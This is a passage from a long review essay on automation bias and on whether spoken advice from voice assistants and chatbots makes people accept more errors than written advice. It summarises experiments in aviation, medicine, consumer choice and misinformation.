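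The trial's main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. In the analysis that Fang and colleagues released in March 2025, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. With the engaging voice, dependence was 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale. These advantages faded among heavy users, and heavy use of the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people. These results are tentative because comparing people at equal times of use weakens the protection randomisation gives. The voices themselves lengthened use, so a text user and a voice user who both spent six minutes a day may already have been different sorts of people.

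Even so, the trial does not support the idea that a more human voice automatically creates a stronger bond. Users who typed revealed more about themselves and had more emotional exchanges than those who spoke. The trial did not measure whether any of them accepted bad advice. Requests for advice made up a larger share of the conversations with the neutral voice, while the engaging voice drew more small talk. If people take their practical questions to the plainer voice, the most lifelike assistant may not pose most of the risk. The instructions that produced the two voices also changed what ChatGPT said, so tone alone may not explain the difference.

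### The failed replication

The theory's founding result has not held up for desktop computers. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Participants gave the computer an average rating of 5.7 whether they rated it on the same machine or on another one. Heyselaar also did not find the sign of white lies seen in the original experiment.

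The original difference, measured in 20 people, was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The new study's results make a difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely. Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines, since people now assume that computers share data. Both of her averages are close to the original "polite" score, but this is weak evidence because the two studies were done three decades apart in different countries.

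Heyselaar thinks the effect is specific to "emergent" technology. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly wrote documents and emails, so a computer that commented on its own teaching was a novelty. She cites experiments in which people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and Alexa. She also cites experiments in which they did not, with a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. *One size fits all?* supports her view with the finding that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans.

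Novelty is hard to assess as an explanation because nobody measured it independently. Text chatbots were uncommon in 2003. Two of Heyselaar's three positive examples were machines that talk, so voice explains them about as well as novelty does. Her own experiment weakens the claim that the faintest social cue is enough for everyone, but because it used no voice, it provides little evidence about a machine that laughs and interrupts.

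*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies to her that chatbots are still emerging and that they give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. If newness matters, a voice should lose its influence as people get used to it, perhaps within weeks, but if the richer cues matter, its influence should grow with each more lifelike model. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which experienced users gradually develop habits specific to machines that replace their habits for dealing with people. Someone who has caught an assistant in several errors might then learn to check it, however human it sounds.

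### Less checking, whatever the accuracy

It is still plausible that a lifelike voice leads people to treat a system as someone talking to them, which is a more modest claim than Reeves and Nass made. People seldom ask someone who is talking to them for sources, so this view predicts that the more human a voice sounds, the less listeners will check its advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Some findings count against this. In doctoral research described by Georgia Tech, Sidney Scott-Sharoni had people answer trivia questions, see an AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. The more human-like they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. This is a correlation, and it surprised Scott-Sharoni, but it makes sense if people assume that a human-like adviser is as fallible as a human. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*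 reports that when people identified with a voice assistant's personality, they enjoyed it more but were also more critical. Accuracy may matter too. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people invested more money with a system with a standard southern English accent than with one with a regional accent, but only when the system was paying good returns.

Less checking would affect people's responses differently from an urgent tone. Suppose that checking always reveals whether an answer is right, and that people who don't check follow 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. People who check half of the answers then follow 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If a more human voice cuts checking to a quarter of answers, they follow 85% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Sensitivity falls from about 2.12 to 1.56, while bias barely moves, from −0.22 to −0.26.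 On the warning researchers' account, an urgent voice should shift bias without changing sensitivity. The contrast disappears when listeners can't check, because a human voice could then mislead them only by making the answer itself more believable.

The two views also disagree about which voice is hardest to resist. Warning researchers would expect it to be a hurried, commanding voice, even if it is obviously synthetic. Social psychologists would expect a calm voice that sounds like a person to have more influence. An experiment could settle this by pairing each manner of speaking with both a robotic and a lifelike voice, giving people some wrong answers, and recording how often they check those answers.

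## The view from automation research: reliability and workload drive reliance

Automation researchers would not expect either voice to matter much in that experiment. They think people rely on a system because it is usually right and because checking it takes time and attention. Raja Parasuraman, Dietrich Manzey, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Joachim Meyer, among others, developed this view largely by studying pilots, operators and students whose equipment displayed information through gauges, lights and lines of text. People made errors by following that equipment even though it had no personality and often no voice.

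The reasoning comes down to a little arithmetic. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer costs its user an hour, and a check takes five minutes and always exposes an error. Checking saves three minutes per answer on average (5% of an hour) but takes five, so the user does better not to check. With a 90% accurate assistant, checking saves six minutes and is worth the trouble. In general, it pays to check when

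(1 − p) × L > C

where p is the system's accuracy, L is the loss from a wrong answer and C is the cost of a check. A user who keeps to this rule accepts no errors from the 90% assistant and five in every hundred answers from the 95% one. She is still better off with the second assistant, which costs her an average of three minutes per answer instead of five.

Tone of voice is not in the formula, so it could matter only by changing what the user believes about p or L, or by making a check harder. People should also learn more about a system's accuracy from using it than from its voice. But real users seldom make this calculation. Parasuraman and Riley, who call over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", point out that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use a system.

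### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the system did not announce it. For example, a driver might miss a barrier across the road because her navigation did not mention it. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The driver would make this error if she turned the wrong way into a one-way street because the navigation told her to.

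Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. At one point the cockpit's alert display reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Nearly every pilot who got the alert shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough to confirm a fire. Afterwards, they tended to remember supporting signs that had not been there. The study had no group without automation, so it could not show whether the pilots would have done better unaided.

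An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 supplied that comparison. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated missions on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them also had an automated aid, which displayed events and the correct response in a corner of the screen. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The table shows how many events each group handled correctly on average.

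| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, students using it caught 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not match her reported average of 2.44 misses in six.) The aided students also followed almost two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

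Yet the aid raised the overall score by five points, because it was right 88% of the time. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping at roughly 80% accuracy. That figure is rough partly because the researchers counted any response to a silent event as a success, even a wrong one. Still, the table shows why someone who looks only at total performance might miss the problem.

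The aided students guessed that their aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They expected its instructions to be wrong about as often as they thought it missed events, or roughly one time in five. They mostly followed the instructions anyway, even though a perfectly accurate gauge was on the same screen. Saving time does not explain this very well, because checking the gauge took only a glance.

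### Why people don't look

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and complacency, and gives attention a central role in explaining them. Complacency means poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator looks at the automated task less and less often, and as long as the system works, nothing discourages the habit. When the system fails, the operator may be looking elsewhere, or may glance at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. On this account, the main drawback of checking the system is that it takes attention away from other tasks.

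Skitka's students fit the account only in part. Their joystick task competed continuously with the gauges for attention, which should have made them complacent. But the students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than the others, and they found the work equally difficult, so giving the gauges less attention brought no visible gain elsewhere. They may have felt that the gauges were no longer their job. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, although this could be because students who kept checking also noticed more of its mistakes.

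If people obey bad instructions because they don't look at the contrary evidence, they should stop obeying them once they see it. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, a computer indicates that an aircraft's first engine is on fire, while the gauges show that the second engine is failing. Seventy students each chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally went with the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Two other groups of students, who read about a car and a nuclear power station, averaged −0.01 and 0.04.

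Skitka concluded that people who make errors of commission mostly fail to check the other evidence, rather than checking it and discounting it. If so, designers could prevent many errors by showing the evidence beside the advice, and an assistant's voice would have little influence. But the scenarios gave exact reliabilities, which users almost never have, and participants did not have to operate a joystick at the same time. The pilots' false memories also suggest that an alert can change what people think they saw. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later attributed errors of commission partly to a belief that automated aids have better judgement (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000).

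The scenarios did reveal a different bias, which was that students preferred acting to doing nothing, whichever source favored action. In the power-station story, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other that all was well. The averages imply that students shut the reactor down in about 68% of cases when the computer indicated the need and 69% when the gauges did. Assistants usually recommend doing something, so people may sometimes follow their advice for reasons unrelated to voice or accuracy.

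### Training, accountability and experience

In a second experiment with the simulated missions, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, a third of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Students told that they must verify the aid's instructions did not make significantly fewer errors than students told only that they could.

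One remedy had some effect. Students whose training explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students given the usual training. The added explanation did not reduce errors of omission. This makes sense, since a wrong instruction can remind people of their training, but they get no such reminder when the system fails to flag a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A one-third reduction is consistent with that conclusion and still useful.

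Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and her colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, perhaps because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. In the student experiment from 2000, imposing accountability for overall performance or for accurate decisions helped. Professional pilots may have had less room for improvement because they are already accountable for their work.

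Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and reported that simple practice does not cure complacency. Expertise still offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

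### When people stop listening

People can also stop paying attention to a system that warns them too often. Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. For example, a device that warns pilots of a hazard present on one flight in 10,000 might detect 99% of real hazards and give a false alarm on only 1% of safe flights. In a million flights, it would catch 99 of the 100 real hazards but give 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe flights, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be true.

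A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would get about five false alarms annually and meet a real hazard once in 20 years. She could not tell from experience that the device is 99% accurate. The designer could make it less sensitive, so that it caught 90 of the 100 hazards and gave a false alarm on one safe flight in 10,000. Almost half of the alarms would then be true, but the device would miss ten hazards instead of one. False alarms mainly reduce what Meyer calls compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, while missed hazards reduce reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent.

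The ground-proximity warning systems that airlines used in the 1970s told crews to "Pull up" in a loud recorded voice. Early versions gave many needless warnings, and pilots often waited to confirm the danger before they climbed. In 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 hit hills near Madrid, killing 181 people, after its crew failed to climb as the warning required. The crash doesn't establish that earlier false alarms caused the inaction, since the crew had also mistaken their position. But few spoken messages sound more urgent than "Pull up", and crews still hesitated. An urgent voice gets people's attention, but their response seems to depend a good deal on whether earlier warnings proved correct.

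The mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002 was a different kind of failure. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same height when an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, a synthetic voice from the jet's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the cargo plane's system told its crew to descend. The Russian crew noticed the contradiction but obeyed the controller, and the cargo crew followed their system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

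Several facts would have favoured the controller over the system even if both commands had arrived as text, so the crew's choice can't simply be attributed to his human voice. The controller spoke first, the crew had already begun to descend when the system contradicted him, and he then repeated the instruction. German investigators also found that the international rules about which command should take priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had no track record of such conflicts to go on, and only seconds in which to check. The accident does show that people who refuse to defer to a machine may be deferring to someone else.

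### Wrong advice from language models

Automation bias also occurs outside aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Language models make the problem harder in one respect, because a chatbot's user often has only the answer and the chatbot's own reasons for it, while a pilot can check an alert against an engine gauge.

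Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the comparison group got good advice rather than none, the gap includes both the loss of useful help and the harm done by misleading help, but it is still large for people whose training had covered the risk.

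Those physicians never learned which recommendations were wrong. The automation researchers' view depends heavily on the expectation that people who do learn this will correct their reliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four conversations established its track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

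| Fifth question | Did participants see the correct answers along the way? | Switched after four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

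People learned how reliable the assistant was when they received feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). In the last two rows, the researchers assigned feedback at random, so differences between groups of recruits are unlikely to explain the result.

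Some of this deference was understandable. The researchers chose puzzles that mislead intuition, and participants initially got 49% right, about chance level. Even when they were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. People who do this poorly on their own lose little on average by following an adviser of unknown quality. The 61% in the first row is harder to excuse, because those participants had just watched the assistant fail four times out of four. With two choices, the sensible response to an adviser that is always wrong is to pick the other answer. Yet they mostly followed its advice, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

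On the questions they were unsure of, participants could hardly tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first experiment, 76% of them switched when the assistant argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about −0.2, which is not significantly different from zero, and their bias (c) was about −0.8, which means they were strongly inclined to accept either kind of argument. They judged arguments better when they were more confident in their own answer. Across all four experiments, people who were 90% sure were about 17 percentage points more likely to yield to a true argument than to a false one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% sure.

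Participants without feedback could also detect some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the assistant, they accepted 81% of its true arguments and 48% of its false ones. But resisting a false argument did not make them warier of the next one, because they doubted the claim without losing trust in the assistant. To conclude that an adviser is bad, people have to be sure it was wrong, and few were sure without an answer key. This casts doubt on the idea that ordinary use teaches people how far to rely on a system. It may teach them a great deal about relying on one for navigation, where a wrong turn soon becomes obvious, but very little about relying on one for history or medicine.

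Jones and colleagues also replaced the language model with another participant in some conversations. They told decision-makers only that they were talking to "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to the model correctly guessed that it was an AI. Across all trials, decision-makers agreed with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The model had this advantage from the first conversation, before it had any record. After it had been right four times, 90% of decision-makers switched to its answer, compared with 55% when it had been right twice and wrong twice. For human advisers, a perfect record added only six points, perhaps because their explanations were often poor even when their answers were right. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's.

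The study has limits that matter for everyday advice. Participants earned no money for correct answers and had only five short chats with the model. The model argued for answers it had been given, which may be more or less persuasive than an honest mistake. All of the conversations were in text.

### How much room this leaves for a voice

Jones and colleagues found that the form of advice mattered a great deal, even to people who knew exactly how accurate the source had been. Some participants had a conversation with an assistant, while others saw only a bare message stating that an answer was correct. The record of accuracy and the feedback were the same in both cases. After four right answers, 67% of participants switched following a conversation, compared with 25% following a bare message. After four wrong answers, the figures were 21% and 6%.

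This is not purely an effect of style, because a conversation contains arguments. It is also not direct evidence about speech, though it gives some idea of what to expect from a voice. The advantage of conversation fell from 42 percentage points to 15 once people had seen the assistant fail, as the automation view predicts. However, conversation multiplied the odds of switching by about six after a good record and about four after a bad one, and that difference is not statistically significant. A bad record made people less persuadable in general, but it did not clearly make them less responsive to presentation.

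The view therefore predicts that any effect of a voice will shrink, at least in percentage points, when listeners see the assistant make errors. The effect should be greatest when the assistant is usually right and its answers are slow to check. The accent experiment that Cohn and colleagues cite fits this prediction, since the accent mattered only while returns were good.

Suppose that a persuasive voice raises the share of unchecked wrong answers that people accept from 40% to 60%, and that a check always exposes an error. If listeners check 80% of answers, the voice raises the share of all errors they accept from 8% to 12%. If they check only 10%, it raises the share from 36% to 54%. But listeners may check rarely because the assistant rarely errs, so a more reliable assistant can do less harm in total even if each of its errors is more likely to be accepted. If the assistant checked 80%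 of the time is wrong 200 times in 1,000 answers, and the one checked 10% of the time is wrong only 20 times, the voice adds eight accepted errors with the first and about four with the second.

Social psychologists and researchers who study warnings could accept most of this and still disagree about what happens when people get no feedback. People who cannot learn p from experience have to guess it, and the voice is one of the few cues they have. Someone who hears a voice assistant repeat a false claim about the news, as NewsGuard's testers did, will usually get no correction, and later correct answers will give her no reason to look for one.

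## Do people accept more errors when they hear advice than when they read it?

The simplest way to test whether a voice matters is to give some people advice aloud and others the same advice in writing. The three views predict different results. Warning researchers expect listeners to follow more advice, both good and bad, and social psychologists expect listeners to question it less. Automation researchers expect little difference unless speech makes the advice harder to check. Speech probably does, since a reader who suspects a contradiction can reread the previous sentence, while a listener has to remember it or ask to hear it again.

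### Following spoken recommendations

The best evidence on what people do comes from marketing research. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) reports five online experiments with 6,103 adults. People followed recommendations more often when they heard them than when they read them. This held for human and automated voices, and for hypothetical choices and choices that had consequences.

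*Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, an earlier poster by the same researchers, describes some of the experimental designs. In one experiment, 778 people heard or read a recommendation for one of two word games, then chose a game and had to complete it. Listeners chose the recommended game more often than readers did. If the poster's coefficient is an ordinary difference in log odds, speech would raise a 50% chance of choosing the recommended game to about 59%. Reese (2023), who interviewed the researchers for *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, describes the effect as small but consistent.

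Two results count against the idea that people follow spoken advice more than written advice because a voice seems human. In an experiment with 724 people, some heard a recommendation and others saw it typed or handwritten. The handwriting seemed more human than the voice, yet people were more likely to follow the spoken recommendation. The researchers also showed a written recommendation one word at a time, with each word disappearing shortly after it appeared. Reese reports that people were as likely to follow this text as speech, although the text had no speaker, pitch or accent.

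Mariadassou and her colleagues conclude that speech is persuasive partly because it is fleeting. People feel an urgent need to settle the matter while they still have the information. This urgency can arise even when an assistant sounds calm, unlike the urgency that warning researchers measure, which comes from a fast or alarmed voice.

None of this shows over-reliance, because the recommendations concerned things like brownies, blenders and beer, where there is often no wrong answer. The messages were also short, and people chose soon after getting them. Levav told Reese that the information has less influence later, when it is less salient.

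The poster also describes an experiment in which 592 people either heard or read headlines about bad events in various places. Those who heard the headlines found the places less appealing to visit, but did not believe the headlines more than those who read them. The difference in appeal was only just statistically significant (p = 0.029). If this difference is real, speech can affect people's preferences without changing what they believe, and studies that only ask people how credible an answer is could miss part of a voice's effect.

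Other shopping studies suggest the same but are harder to interpret. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* found that a voice assistant's recommendations changed choices more than written customer reviews did. But the advice also came from different sources, so the voice may not be the reason. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, found that people were more likely to pay for an upgrade when dealing with a voicebot than in an equivalent exchange on a screen. The people using the voicebot also spoke instead of typing or clicking, which may itself affect spending.

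### Comparing options by ear

Spoken options are also harder to compare than written ones. *Not-so Easy Listening* (Munz and Morwitz, 2020) reports fifteen experiments on shopping by voice. Listeners were worse than readers at telling options apart because they had to remember one option while hearing the next. They chose the recommended item more often, presumably because a recommendation spares people the comparison. But they also put off choosing more often, which suggests that they weren't following recommendations just to get the decision over with.

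Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* describes newer experiments with over 4,000 people. The problem is worst with facts that are hard to judge without a comparison. For example, few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they learn that another dictionary has 10,000. When participants judged a multivitamin against recommended levels of its ingredients, listeners gave less extreme ratings than readers, whether the vitamin compared well or badly with those levels.

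In another experiment, people tried to reorder snack bars that were out of stock, and the seller offered a substitute with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. Listeners accepted it more often when the offer compared the two products directly, for example by stating how many more grams of protein the new bar had.

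In signal detection terms, this looks like a loss of sensitivity. In the earlier invented example, readers follow 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If listening lowered their sensitivity from 1.10 to 0.80 without changing their bias, they would follow about 76% of right advice and 46% of wrong advice. If the adviser were right nine times in ten, they would follow slightly less advice overall (73% instead of 76%) but accept more errors. A researcher who measured only how often they followed advice would wrongly conclude that speech had made them less deferential.

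This difficulty probably matters more for long answers. The American Marketing Association's *Does Listening to the News vs. Reading It Change What We Remember?* describes research in which people who listened to a news story understood it more superficially, and with more emphasis on its emotional parts, than people who read it. Someone who hears an assistant describe a medicine may likewise remember an alarming side effect but not how rare it is.

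### When the answer is false

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz tested whether errors are harder to notice in speech, using two experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Participants believed they were testing a new search engine or smart speaker called Yoursearch. Half read six answers laid out like search results, and half heard the same words in Alexa's voice. The questions covered health, plain facts such as the number of bones in the body, and what to do in situations like a nosebleed. Three answers were accurate and three contained false information, including advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it.

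In both experiments, listeners rated the answers more credible overall than readers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time. The table, calculated from the researchers' fitted models, shows that the difference was mostly in ratings of false answers.

| Answers | Readers' rating | Listeners' rating | Difference |
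|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, first experiment | 5.73 | 5.85 | 0.12 |
| False, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.49 | 0.33 |
| Accurate, second experiment | 5.75 | 5.86 | 0.11 |
| False, second experiment | 5.25 | 5.55 | 0.30 |

(The article's text gives both groups an average of 5.79 for accurate answers in the first experiment, but this fits neither its overall averages nor its model.)

Listeners' and readers' ratings of accurate answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount. False information lowered readers' ratings by 0.57 points in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second, but listeners' ratings by only 0.36 and 0.31. The drop was therefore nearly two-fifths smaller for listeners, though the confidence intervals are wide and the true difference could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds.

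The second experiment repeated the first with a preregistered plan, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the effect is modest. Utz writes in *Hearing or Reading* that people regard false information as "far more credible" when an assistant reads it out, but a difference of a third of a point on a seven-point scale does not justify that wording. People who read the false answers also found them credible, rating them above 5 out of 7.

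Gaiser and Utz also varied whether an answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. In the first experiment, readers rated answers without a source about as low as those with a less reputable one, while listeners rated them about as high as those with a reputable one (5.79 against 5.80). In the second experiment, listeners again did not rate unsourced answers lower, but readers rated them only slightly lower, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant in the overall test.

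People sometimes notice what a speaker leaves out. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. They mentioned a missing inspection grade more often when a conversation had left it out than when a Yelp listing had. They mentioned it even more often when the conversation included a pause, a cue that an assistant doesn't give when it answers smoothly.

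The results also rest on very few materials. Everyone got false answers to the same three questions, and all the listeners heard the same voice. Gaiser and Utz acknowledge that some participants may have known Alexa and formed expectations of it. They do not describe the voice's apparent gender, age or accent, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from speech in general and how much from that particular voice. Participants heard recordings and could not ask follow-up questions. They also only rated the answers, so the experiments do not show whether anyone would have acted on them.

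### Speech or conversation?

Unlike a page of search results, a smart speaker talks aloud and answers like a partner in a conversation. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of voice and conversational style. They presented the same information to 1,222 people, either as a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing out the answer, or a video of an Alexa speaker reading it aloud. In the second experiment, some participants got versions without the brand names.

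Half of the answers each person received contained errors, and the researchers swapped which topics had them so that, unlike in the earlier study, the comparison did not depend on the choice of topic. The errors included contradictions that a careful person could catch without knowing the subject. One answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. Utz describes another that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms.

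In both experiments, people who heard the answers were worse at telling accurate from flawed ones than people who read the encyclopedia page. The typed chatbot's results were less consistent:

| Comparison of how well people told accurate from flawed answers | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa against encyclopedia | Worse with Alexa | Worse with Alexa |
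| Alexa against typed chatbot | Worse with Alexa | No significant difference |
| Typed chatbot against encyclopedia | No significant difference | Worse with the chatbot |

The first experiment suggests that hearing advice makes people more likely to accept errors, while the second suggests that the conversational format is responsible. Anderl and colleagues think that both contribute, which would put a typed chatbot between Alexa and the encyclopedia. The results in the table fit this explanation, since a small effect often reaches statistical significance in one experiment but not in the next. But the typed chatbot differed from the encyclopedia page in more than its conversational format. Its words appeared at a pace set by the machine, so viewers had to follow along before they could reread them.

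*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, which involved no speech, provides more evidence for an effect of conversation. People found false health texts more credible as a chatbot conversation than as an online article, although the two formats did not differ in credibility overall. A discussion forum had a similar effect. However, Anderl and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when ChatGPT's conversational nature was less obvious. It is therefore unclear whether speech adds anything to the effect of conversation. If it does, its effect is probably smaller than the whole difference between a smart speaker and a web page.

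Anderl and colleagues also asked how much people felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, the average was 3.4 out of 7 for Alexa, 3.7 for ChatGPT and 2.5 for the encyclopedia. This sense of social presence might explain why both agents seemed more credible than the encyclopedia, but not why Alexa did better than ChatGPT. People found speech harder to process, as the comparison account requires, but people who found the information harder to process also rated it less credible. The difficulty should therefore have made Alexa less convincing overall, though it could still have made particular errors harder to notice. Anderl and colleagues did not manipulate any of these impressions, so the correlations only suggest possible causes.

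Of 600 people recruited for the first experiment, 44 admitted to looking up the information online, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three groups. Social psychologists would expect listeners to check less, but with so few checkers, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The researchers excluded these 44 people, so the errors that listeners missed were not due to looking things up less often. Either listeners found the flaws harder to notice, or they found the answers more believable.

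When asked about information sources in general, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than either kind of agent. Yet they found the same content more credible from an agent than on an encyclopedia page. People who say in a survey that they distrust voice assistants may therefore still believe what one tells them.

### Worse decisions without more trust

In *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), Stokes, Sanker and colleagues gave 218 Americans an imaginary budget for keeping roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $3,000. Salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three, because the expected loss from not salting was then at least $1,000. Participants made 12 such decisions from forecasts and earned a small bonus for money left over.

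One group saw a complete chart of the likely temperatures. The others saw the chart without its temperature scale, plus a paragraph that they could read or play as audio. The paragraph gave the most likely temperature, the middle half of the range and the extremes. Listeners made fewer rational decisions than readers. They more often failed to salt when they should have, and more often salted when there was no need.

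Errors in both directions suggest a loss of sensitivity, and another result supports this. Stokes and colleagues estimated the temperature at which people were equally likely to salt or not. It was within about 0.2°F of the ideal for both readers and listeners, with no significant difference between them. Listeners made less consistent decisions than readers but were no more reckless on average.

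Even so, listeners were more confident than readers, averaging 85.5 on a scale from 50 to 100, compared with 82.4. They did not trust the forecast significantly more, as measured by their combined ratings of its clarity, accuracy and usefulness. An earlier study by Stokes and others had found greater trust in spoken forecasts, but that effect did not replicate here. The extra confidence is a concern because a listener who feels sure has less reason to check.

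Participants could replay the audio as often as they liked, but in 69% of cases they played it only once, and few wrote down the numbers. A replay option may therefore do little for people who don't feel they need it. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) similarly reports, from Gaiser's doctoral research, that smart speaker users rarely question the answers and that tools for verifying them help only people who use them.

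The experiment divided people among eight groups, six of which heard different voices, so only about 27 people read the text. The test of decision types also seems to treat each person's 12 decisions as independent, which would overstate the certainty of its result. The forecasts were uncertain but never false, so people who misjudged them were making their own mistakes rather than accepting errors in the forecasts.

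### Evidence against an effect

The difference between speech and text may be hard to detect in everyday use. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, with 618 people in the first survey and 485 in the last. People who saw the AI as a social actor tended to enjoy it more and think it more intelligent, and these impressions helped explain how credible they found it. Whether people mainly typed or talked did not explain credibility in this way. The researchers also did not find that changes in a person's impressions led to later changes in how credible that person found the AI.

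This seriously challenges the idea that talking to an assistant steadily builds belief in it, but it is weaker evidence about whether people accept more errors. Users chose whether to type or talk, and those who distrust spoken answers may have chosen to type. The survey also measured how credible users found the AI in general, which can differ sharply from how they react to a particular answer, as the encyclopedia ratings showed.

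In an experiment by Tessitore and colleagues, people worked through story-based tasks in live conversations with ChatGPT, by text or by voice. A nine-item questionnaire showed no significant differences in perceived truthfulness, doubts about accuracy, usefulness or ease of use. People who talked reported more trust in technological systems in general, but if the nine questions were independent, at least one would show a difference that significant by chance about 16% of the time. If separate groups used each version, the reported statistics imply only about 65 participants. A sample that small would usually miss an effect the size of the one Gaiser and Utz found.

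### Three possible causes

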